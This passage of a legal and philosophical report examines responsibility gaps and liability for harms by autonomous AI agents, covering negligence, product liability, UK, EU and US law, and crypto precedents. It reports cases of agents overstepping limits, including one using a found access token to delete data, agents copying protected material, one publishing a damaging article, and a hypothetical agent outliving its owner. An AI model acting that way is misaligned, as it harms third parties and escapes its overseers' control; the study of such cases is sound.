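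Some harms from AI systems would be crimes if a person committed them. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. The programmers built the weapon to choose for itself and may have warned about its limits. The officer ordered its use, but not this attack. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

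Sparrow's argument requires a weapon autonomous enough to excuse the officer who deploys it, but not so much like a person that the weapon itself could be blamed. It isn't clear that any existing system meets both conditions. Sparrow also concludes that deploying such a weapon is wrong, but if so, an officer who deploys it anyway has done wrong and can answer for that. He could fairly reply that blame for taking a forbidden risk is not blame for a massacre. Even so, the officer would be to blame for deploying the weapon, and a tribunal could question them about it.

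The legal scholar John Danaher (2016) argues that injured people look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that as robots cause more of the harm, people will often find none. He calls this the retribution gap. He thinks it is much harder to fill than other gaps because an innocent party can pay compensation, as some liability rules already require, but nobody can deserve punishment on another's behalf. Danaher expects more scapegoating and less confidence in the rule of law. There may have been some scapegoating after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, when people in a city near Phoenix attacked Waymo's self-driving cars, apparently in retaliation, although Waymo had nothing to do with the crash.

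Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that "the" responsibility gap is really several, and they divided it into four:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm. This is the gap Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved cannot explain to those affected what happened and why, because they don't understand the system well enough.
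- **Public accountability gap:** officials cannot explain or justify to citizens a decision that a system helped to make.
- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who build and use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

The division matters because the gaps can occur separately and need different remedies. A city official may be entirely to blame for buying a bad chatbot but unable to explain any of its answers. The active gap opens before any harm happens, and training or clearer job descriptions might close it, but they could not close a culpability gap that already exists.

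### Who can still answer

Someone who cannot control a machine once it is running may still have chosen to run it. Drunk drivers are responsible for a crash even if they were too drunk to avoid it, because they were sober when they decided to drink. Similarly, the maker of the galloping dog chose to sell families a toy that changes its own gait. Even if the company cannot explain why the dog galloped, it can explain what it tested and why it thought the risk acceptable. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* applies the same idea to AI in general, tracing ethical failures to human design choices and weak governance.

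This is the strongest reply to Matthias because its premises are that the machine is unpredictable, as he claims, and that its maker already knew this. It no longer works when releasing the machine was reasonable. Matthias's example is a program that detects lung cancer in rural areas with no pathologist. Its makers let it raise false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. A healthy patient who receives a frightening diagnosis deserves an explanation and help, but the clinic did nothing wrong by using the program.

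Long chains of delegation also weaken the reply. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was innocent, and the agents that did the copying are two steps away from it. Mukherjee and Chang want investigators to use the agents' observable features as evidence about the people behind them. For instance, an agent's safeguards are evidence of how much care its makers took. This would help establish the responsibility of a developer who left the safeguards out, but it would help less with a user who didn't know that the agent could launch others.

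Another proposal is that a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a general, agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. It resembles the convention that ministers resign over their department's failures even if they did not cause them. The arrangement gives victims someone to question and the person who agreed a strong reason to be careful. It would not satisfy people who think that punishment must be deserved, because agreeing to take the blame for a massacre does not make anyone guilty of it. It also works only while the person who agreed is still around to answer for the weapon.

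A group may be responsible even when none of its members is. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by placing autonomous weapons within the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility between those who give orders and those who carry them out. A company is similar, since it makes decisions by known procedures, keeps records and can change its conduct. This reply works well for OpenAI but badly for a thousand strangers who each improved an open-source program, because they never decided anything together.

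The philosopher Luciano Floridi doubts that shared responsibility is enough. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* describes his view that AI is a new kind of agency, able to act effectively without understanding or intention. Giessler's seminar slides, *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (2026), summarise his 2025 conclusion that the user, operator and developer are all responsible, but each so slightly that responsibility no longer works. In this account, the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator configured the system but did not choose the act, and the developer built the system but not the harmful behaviour.

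Maximilian Kiener draws the opposite conclusion from the involvement of so many people. The Museum of Synthetic Voices quotes him as writing in 2025 that there is no gap but "an abundance of responsibility". The disagreement depends on whether responsibility is divided among the people involved. Nissenbaum argued that compensation can be divided this way but blame cannot. If three people plan a robbery together, each is fully to blame, not one-third. That seems right for people who were each seriously careless, but it is less convincing for people who each made a small and understandable mistake, because their faults may not add up to anything as bad as the result. Floridi's idea is more persuasive as psychology. People who each feel slightly responsible may all leave the checking to somebody else, and the experiments on delegation give some reason to expect that.

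Some philosophers would leave certain gaps open. Danaher notes that a retribution gap gives an opportunity to people who think criminal justice relies too much on punishment. He later argued that a gap can be welcome when every option is terrible, as when two patients need a hospital's only ventilator. Letting a machine choose might spare a doctor the guilt. But the same arrangement would also benefit an administrator who bought too few ventilators. A gap in blame is harmless only if the victims still get help and someone still has the job of preventing the next case.

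### An anonymous operator and a dead one

A responsibility gap is real if an investigator with every relevant record, including private messages, payments and logs, still could not identify anyone who was malicious or careless. If the investigator could identify such a person, then somebody is responsible and the difficulty is finding them.

MJ Rathbun's operator would meet Matthias's conditions for responsibility, which are knowledge and control. Even if they knew nothing about the article in advance, they had both during the six days they left the agent running after it appeared. Giessler opens with this incident before turning to Floridi, but responsibility was not spread especially thinly here, because one person set the goal, configured the agent and ignored the results. Calling this a responsibility gap would excuse the operator without philosophical grounds. Shambaugh's problem was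 that he didn't know who the operator was, and he couldn't have found out from a theory of blame.

Leibo and colleagues' agent that outlives its owner is a better candidate for a responsibility gap, but their description leaves out how the owner behaved. If the owner knew that the agent could pay for its own server indefinitely and never arranged for anyone to switch it off, the owner was careless and can still be blamed after death. In that case somebody was responsible, but nobody is left to answer for the harm by explaining, apologising or intervening.

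Now suppose that the owner was careful. They limited what the agent could do, named an heir and set a date for it to shut down. The owner and the heir then died in the same accident, a server update erased the shutdown date, and years later the agent harmed someone in a way that testing had given no reason to expect. If the developer and the host had also taken reasonable care, this would be a true responsibility gap, because even complete records would not reveal anyone at fault.

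The responsibility gap would probably not last long, because once the victim complains to the company hosting the agent, someone there knows about the harm and can stop it. If the company keeps taking the agent's payments and does nothing, it is responsible for whatever the agent does next. Leibo and colleagues prefer to ask which obligations are useful to assign, rather than who deserves blame. That approach is sensible here because a duty to act on complaints works even when nobody was at fault for the original harm. The gap could persist if the agent ran on many machines whose owners could not tell what they were hosting. But someone would have had to build it that way, and an investigator would want to question that person if they were still alive.

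## Legal analysis of what developers, deployers and users owe

A victim who can identify at least one party involved in developing, deploying or using the system has three main routes to compensation. The victim can claim negligence by showing carelessness, or product liability by showing a defect. The third route would make an agent's operator liable for the agent's wrongs, as employers are for wrongs their employees commit at work. A missing operator weakens all three, even against defendants who are easy to find, because much of what the victim must prove depends on what the operator did.

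### Negligence

A victim who claims negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused foreseeable harm.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by a test named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a software company could add a confirmation step before deletions for $10,000 a year, and that without it there is a 5% chance each year of destroying data worth $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000, so leaving out the step is careless. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected loss would be $5,000 and the company could reasonably do without the step.

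Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, warns that this test is hard to apply to AI agents because they are unpredictable and opaque. If experts' estimates of P differ by a factor of ten, as the two figures in the example do, a court can't tell whether the defendant was careless.

Causation is even harder to prove, because even a well-made agent makes some mistakes, and its developer can argue that the mistake in question would have happened anyway. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice, where a patient can recover damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If there was a 30% probability that careless testing caused a $20,000 loss, the developer would pay $6,000.

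Users owe care too. Herbosch argues that the developer can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, because it chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. But a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool while knowing its error rate should, in this view, share the responsibility. A user's responsibility grows with their ability to understand the risk, so developers have a duty to explain it. Third parties whom the system could harm don't see that explanation, so it protects them only if the user acts on it.

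### Product liability

American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake, the maker is strictly liable for the resulting crash. If every car has the same weak brake, the victim generally has to show that a safer design was reasonable, which is close to proving negligence.

Most harmful output from an AI model comes from its training, and every copy has the same weights. Herbosch therefore expects courts to look for a design defect, and proposes treating poor training data as the equivalent of a manufacturing defect. Victims would then not have to show that the developer could reasonably have done better, but they would still have to show that the data were poor and led to the harm. Few outsiders see a model's training data.

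### Treating an agent like an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits at work, even if the employer was careful. Under the same rule, the operator of an AI agent would be liable whenever the agent did something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, rejected vicarious liability for the acts of AI systems under English law in July 2026. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so it commits no wrong for which someone else could be liable. An employer is still liable for an employee who misuses AI.

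English law has a partial substitute, the non-delegable duty, which a person cannot escape by giving the work to somebody else. Hospitals owe such a duty to patients, and employers owe one to their staff. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable if its AI harmed a patient, even if the hospital had not been careless in using the system. A stranger harmed by somebody's AI agent has no such relationship to rely on.

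Even if the law made operators as liable for their AI systems as employers are for their employees, it would do little for a victim who cannot find the operator.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The wording covers a company that trains a model, a volunteer who alters it and a hobbyist who runs it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

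The section does not create a new claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did. The two arguments are similar enough that lawyers will probably try to present the barred one as an argument about foreseeability.

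Defendants can easily blame an operator who never appears in court. Suppose a victim spends $20,000 on recovering data, and a jury assigns 90% of the fault to an unknown operator and 10% to a developer. For financial losses, California generally lets a victim collect the full amount from any defendant who was at fault, so the developer would owe $20,000. In a state that limits each defendant to its own share, the developer would owe $2,000. In either state, the developer would owe nothing if it persuaded the jury that the operator was entirely to blame.

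### The UK taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, under the private law of England and Wales. It does not bind courts, which have decided very few cases about AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), its main conclusion is that existing law can generally handle such harm without a special regime. Contracts will allocate most losses between companies in the supply chain, and negligence will govern most claims by outsiders. Careless users and developers of narrow applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers of general-purpose models are usually less exposed to liability when other people use their models in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways.

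The taskforce considers a developer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of AI unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Similarly, a knife maker knows that some buyers may stab people but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. When an AI causes harm by acting autonomously, however, the taskforce considers liability "highly likely" for a developer or deployer, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

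A case against a developer could depend on whether the operator ordered the harm. If the operator is hidden, public records may not be enough to establish this, as with MJ Rathbun. The victim normally has the burden of proof, so the operator's anonymity can also protect the developer.

The statement is more helpful when many people each contributed a little. Normally a victim must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. A victim could possibly show this for each careless party in a case like the PocketOS deletion, where one more precaution would have prevented the harm. But if ten programmers each added a careless piece to an agent, and no single piece was necessary or sufficient for the harm, none of them would be liable under the ordinary test. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not ask instead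 whether each person materially contributed to the damage. The victim would still have to identify the contributors and show that each one had breached a duty of care.

The final statement treats someone as a publisher in defamation if they participated in or authorised the publication. People who review an AI system's output beforehand and businesses that deploy AI to publish to the public are more likely to qualify. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to blog but denied reading the article in advance, and was apparently not running a business. An English court might still decide that telling an agent to blog often authorises what it writes. If not, the operator would have lowered their risk of liability by not reading the article, which would give other operators a reason not to check. Freshfields also describes publishing AI output without adequate oversight as a ground for liability,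 so it would be risky for an operator to rely on not having read the output.

English product liability law does little to fill these gaps. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce thinks it probably covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a robot. When software alone causes harm and nobody is at fault, the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether the Act should cover software.

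### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Products already on sale stay under rules from 1985 that left the status of software unclear. Manufacturers are strictly liable for damage their defective products cause. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

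The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. They also state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This comes close to answering Matthias directly. In his example, a toy company could not have predicted that its robot dog would gallop into a child. However, the directive excuses a manufacturer who proves that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so some of the harm that worried Matthias could still go uncompensated.

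Several rules make defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule, including any legal requirement to keep logs. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

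The directive also has rules for a manufacturer who is hard to find or reach. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. If the victim cannot identify anyone liable in the EU, they can ask the distributor, which becomes liable itself unless it names a liable company or its own supplier within a month. The rule gives distributors a strong reason to keep records. But the directive's rules only help find whoever made or imported a product, so the person who ran it can stay hidden.

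The three-year period for suing does not begin until the victim knows, or reasonably should know, who could be liable. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, so if an agent keeps running after its owner is gone, it might cause harm too late for any claim against its maker.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers destroyed data only if the victim did not use the data for work, so PocketOS and its rental-firm customers would have no claim. Invasions of privacy, discrimination and purely financial losses are not enough on their own for a claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

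Article 8 covers victims who find no liable party, or whose liable party is insolvent or no longer exists. Member states may, but need not, use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones for these victims, preferably without public money. The article applies only to damage from defective products, so it does not help someone harmed by a hidden operator who misused a product that was not defective.

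A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. Herbosch describes its presumption of causality, under which a victim who proved fault and harm would not have had to prove the link between them. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A European victim who wants to sue an operator for carelessness therefore depends on ordinary national law.

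### A deletion by an unknown operator

Suppose someone downloads a general-purpose model whose weights a company has published, connects it to a free agent framework written by volunteers, and rents a server under a false name. The agent finds a leaked access token, enters a teacher's online storage account and deletes everything in it. The teacher loses family photographs and the records of a small tutoring business. If anyone found the operator, the teacher would have a good claim against them in most places. The table shows the teacher's chances against the other parties.

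| Possible defendant | California | England and Wales | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Possible if careless, but can blame the operator | Unlikely for misuse, likely for a foreseeable autonomous act | Possible if the release was commercial and the model defective |
| Framework authors | Weak | Weak | Excluded if non-commercial |
| Server host | Weak before a complaint | Weak before a complaint | Probably outside, as a service |
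| Storage platform | Possible, subject to its contract | Possible, subject to its contract | Possible if its security was defective |

**The model developer** is the defendant most likely to have money. In California, AB 316 would stop it from blaming the agent's autonomy, but not from blaming the unknown operator. American courts sometimes refuse to hold someone liable for carelessly enabling another person's wrong, even a foreseeable one, and states already differ on this in gun cases. In England, the developer would resemble the knife maker if the operator had ordered the deletion. If the operator had asked for something harmless and the agent had used the token on its own initiative, the claim would be much stronger, because the PocketOS incident has already shown that agents do this. The storage account's log would show a valid token and a delete command in both cases. The operator's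 instructions would show which one happened, but the operator may have wiped the server that held them.

Under the EU directive, a court would first have to decide whether the company published the weights as part of a commercial activity. Supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial, so a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services might well be covered. The teacher could then argue that a model which uses any credential it finds is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the court agreed, the operator's bad intentions would not reduce the developer's liability. But if the operator had retrained the model to remove its safeguards, the developer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release and outside its control. The teacher could recover only for the photographs, because the tutoring records were for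 work.

The volunteers who wrote the framework probably published it under a licence that disclaims liability. The teacher never agreed to the licence, so it would not bind them. The teacher would still need to show that a particular volunteer's carelessness led to the deletion, and that volunteer might have no money to pay. The EU directive excludes volunteers' non-commercial work. If a company had built the framework into a commercial product, the company would be liable for the framework's defects, but the volunteers would not.

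**The server host** was not obviously careless in renting a machine to a customer who gave no cause for suspicion. The taskforce's exception for people who should have prevented misuse fits a host that ignores a complaint, but the teacher can complain only after losing the files, though that might protect the agent's next victim. The host is more useful to the teacher as a source of evidence than as a defendant. In the United States, the teacher could sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the host's records, and an English court can order a third party caught up in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. The EU directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties in a case and leave disclosure by anyone else to national law. The records might contain only the false name, and an operator who ran the agent at home would have no host.

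**The storage platform** had nothing to do with the agent, but it may be the teacher's best hope of compensation. Perhaps, like Railway in the PocketOS case, it let a token delete data without confirmation. In California and England, the platform's contract would probably limit what it owed. The teacher could also face the unsettled question of whether deleted data counts as damaged property or as a purely financial loss, which is much harder to recover in negligence. The EU directive treats online software as a product, explicitly covers private data and does not let a contract exclude liability. It also keeps the maker of a defective product fully liable when a third party exploits the defect.

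This fallback exists only because the agent exploited a company's weak security to cause harm. Scott Shambaugh had no such fallback, because MJ Rathbun harmed him by publishing an article, without breaking into anything.

### Whether existing law is enough

Herbosch, like the UK taskforce, thinks existing law is mostly adequate. He argues that new technologies often prompt calls for special rules, although older doctrines have adapted to great changes before. The incidents that support Nissenbaum's view also support this one, because a court could judge those companies' decisions by ordinary standards.

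Rossini takes the opposing view, as does Weil (2026). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

This disagreement is partly about what makes the law adequate. The taskforce mainly asked whether English law can give an answer. It can, but in the teacher's case the answer may be that nobody pays. Someone who expects liability law to compensate victims, or to make developers more careful, could accept every legal conclusion in the statement and still want reform.

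The taskforce and Herbosch also disagree about developers. The taskforce expects developers of general-purpose models to escape liability in many cases. Herbosch believes that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that existing American law gives them too little incentive to do so. He therefore wants stricter liability for some training failures, even though he defends the existing framework. But he warns that heavy liability could delay improvements in AI that benefit society but that developers cannot charge for.

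European politicians are divided along similar lines. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Stanciuc quotes Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, accusing colleagues on the left of "screaming for more regulation". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The attack on Hugging Face supports van Sparrentak's point about testing. The product directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and because OpenAI had never put the experimental model on the market.

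In the United States, the Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

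*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the liability tests in the Hawley–Murphy bill. An operator would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. At a Senate hearing on rogue agents, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that existing computer-crime law is hard to apply when no human intended the crime. The bill would partly fix this for developers, but it would be less useful against a careless operator who never thought about hacking, because that operator would lack the required knowledge. For the teacher, the main benefit might be that a criminal case would give the police a reason to look for the operator.

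### Duties that apply before any harm

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to take precautions whether or not anyone has been hurt.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
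| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California and New York require those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. SB 53 also places lighter duties, such as incident reporting, on smaller companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. An operator who only runs someone else's model is not a frontier developer, regardless of how much damage the agent does.

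SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The deletion of a teacher's files would fall far short of a reportable incident. The state attorney general enforces the developers' reporting duties, so the teacher could not sue over a missing framework or a late report. A published framework might still help in an ordinary negligence case by giving the court the company's own account of the precautions it considered necessary. California's suit against OpenAI already uses the company's internal policies in this way.

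Congress might replace these state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put a client's interests ahead of their own. This duty would protect someone whose shopping agent secretly favours one seller, but not the teacher, who was never a client of the agent that deleted the files. The registry might do more for people who aren't an agent's clients, if websites and storage companies refused to deal with unregistered agents.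 Otherwise, an operator who wanted to stay anonymous could choose not to register.

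## Court cases on software that nobody controls, and proposals to sue the software itself

In the four American cases below, courts dealt with programs that their makers could not stop or that had no ordinary owner. The cases are useful precedents for an ownerless agent because the judges had to decide who is responsible for software once its maker has lost or given up control of it. None of the cases involved an AI. The programs did only what their code specified, so no judge had to consider a machine that chose its own methods.

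### Robert Morris's worm

Robert Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he released a self-copying program, or worm, on 2 November 1988. He wanted to show how weak network security was, and he launched the worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris feared that programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes", so he had it copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often copies would contact the same machine, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

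A jury convicted Morris under a federal computer-crime law, and he appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction, holding that the government only had to prove he intended to enter the computers without authorisation. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000, and the sentence included no compensation for the sites. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but it still covers people who deliberately break in and cause damage they did not intend.

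Someone who releases an agent to break into computers would be in much the same position as Morris, and losing control of it later would not be a defence. The case is less useful against someone who tells an agent to earn money and leaves it to find a stolen password by itself, because Morris had chosen the break-ins and written four methods for them, including password guessing. A Senate report on the 1986 law explained that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and such access may be the most anyone could prove against the agent's operator.

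### Serving papers on Ooki DAO

The company bZeroX ran trading software on the Ethereum blockchain that let people use borrowed money to bet on the prices of digital currencies. In August 2021 it handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run shared software. The group later renamed itself Ooki DAO. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) alleged that the company's founders expected the change to put the software beyond the reach of regulators. The software kept offering the same trades and charging fees.

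The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. It described the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*. A plaintiff has to deliver court papers to the defendant to start a lawsuit, but the DAO had no physical address or publicly identifiable members, Proskauer explains. The CFTC put the papers into the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this as proper delivery, according to The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022).

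In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge Orrick of the Northern District of California entered a default judgment against the DAO, which never appeared in court. He called its absence a "strategic decision." He held that the DAO was an association and therefore a "person" under the commodities law, imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered its website shut down. The ruling is weaker authority than one from a contested trial because Orrick took the CFTC's factual allegations as true and only four outside groups argued the DAO's side, in briefs.

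The court's order could make the trading software harder to find without stopping it. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* notes that the order extended to outside web hosts and domain-name companies but did not require anyone to shut down the software on the blockchain.

A court could probably let a victim deliver legal papers to an AI agent in the same way, through its inbox or GitHub account. But delivery only helps if there is someone the law can treat as a defendant. In Ooki DAO's case, people controlled the keys for changing the software and pausing trades. If nobody votes on what an agent does, there is no association to sue.

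People who do share control of an agent through tokens face a greater risk of liability. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal judge in California let users who had lost money in a theft pursue a negligence claim against token holders of the same organisation. The claim treated the token holders as business partners, who can be personally liable for all of a partnership's debts. That theory could help assign responsibility when it is spread across many contributors, at least where they made decisions together.

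### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can own

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hide where digital money came from. A user pays a fixed amount, say 100 ether, into a pool and receives a secret key. Anyone with the key can later withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If many people use the pool, observers cannot tell which deposit matches which withdrawal.

Tornado Cash's developers could change its pools at first. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed this ability, and nobody has been able to alter or delete the pools since. The Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. Six users, one of whom had wanted to donate to Ukraine anonymously, challenged the sanctions.

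They won in the Fifth Circuit, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money even under the sanctions. The appeal judges rejected the trial judge's comparison of the pools to a vending machine, because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. They acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law, but said that Congress would have to change the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

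Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) reports that the ruling left in place sanctions on the Tornado Cash programs that somebody could still change. It also suggests that sanctions on other autonomous, unalterable technologies are now open to challenge. A developer can therefore put software beyond the reach of this sanctions power by giving up all control over it.

The ruling has limited application to an ownerless agent. The judges interpreted one sanctions law and left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could sanction. A large language model is also far too big to run on Ethereum, so an agent that depends on one needs ordinary computers, which have owners who can unplug them. The agent's wallet may be on a blockchain, but a person can own the money in it.

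### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Federal prosecutors also charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, as The Record's *Tornado Cash cofounder dodges money laundering conviction, found guilty of lesser charge* reports. Storm later asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The deadlock left prosecutors free to seek a second trial on the other two charges.

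*Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that more than $1 billion in criminal money passed through the service. Storm, the founder, could not have stopped the pools from accepting it. But the judge had ruled before the trial that a business need not control its customers' money to transmit it. Prosecutors also relied on the developers' continuing work around the pools, such as running a website and setting up a network of paid intermediaries.

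This result is compatible with *Van Loon*, because a person can run an illegal business using a tool that nobody owns. Someone who releases an agent could face a similar case if they then promote it, maintain its website or collect its fees, but would be harder to prosecute this way if they took no money and had no further involvement. Courts elsewhere may be stricter. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering.

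### How a court arrests a ship

A court could at least try to hold Morris, Storm and Ooki's token holders responsible. For cases where there is nobody like that, Leibo and colleagues want to borrow an option from shipping law. In an action in rem, which American federal courts allow, the victim sues the ship itself, even if the owner is unknown or abroad.

1. The victim files a sworn complaint that names the ship as the defendant. The claim must be one that attaches to the ship, such as damage from a collision or unpaid wages.
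2. A judge reviews the complaint and, if it meets the conditions, authorises a warrant for the ship's arrest.
3. A US marshal goes to the ship in port, delivers the papers on board and takes custody. The ship cannot leave.
4. The victim publishes a notice, unless the ship is soon free, so that the owner, the crew and any lenders can come forward.
5. The owner can get the ship back by providing security, usually a bond or an insurer's written promise to pay. The lawsuit continues, with the security in place of the ship.
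6. If nobody provides security, the court can order an auction.
7. The buyer receives the ship free of earlier claims. The court uses the price to pay the costs of custody and then the creditors, in an order fixed by law. The owner gets anything left over.

Suppose a ship causes $3 million of damage to a pier and is sold at auction for $2 million. Custody and the auction cost $150,000, and the crew is owed $250,000 in wages, which are paid before the damage claim. The pier's owner receives $1.6 million and is still $1.4 million short. To recover the rest, the owner would have to find and sue a person or company.

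Arresting a ship is often a way to make a missing owner appear. A ship that cannot sail loses money every day, so the owner or insurer has a strong reason to come forward and provide security, and many cases never reach an auction.

### What a court could seize from an agent

Leibo and colleagues suggest that, after a judgment against an AI agent, a court could seize its operating money or "arrest" its core software. A court would have to deal separately with each thing the agent uses.

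| What the agent has | Who could hand it over or stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
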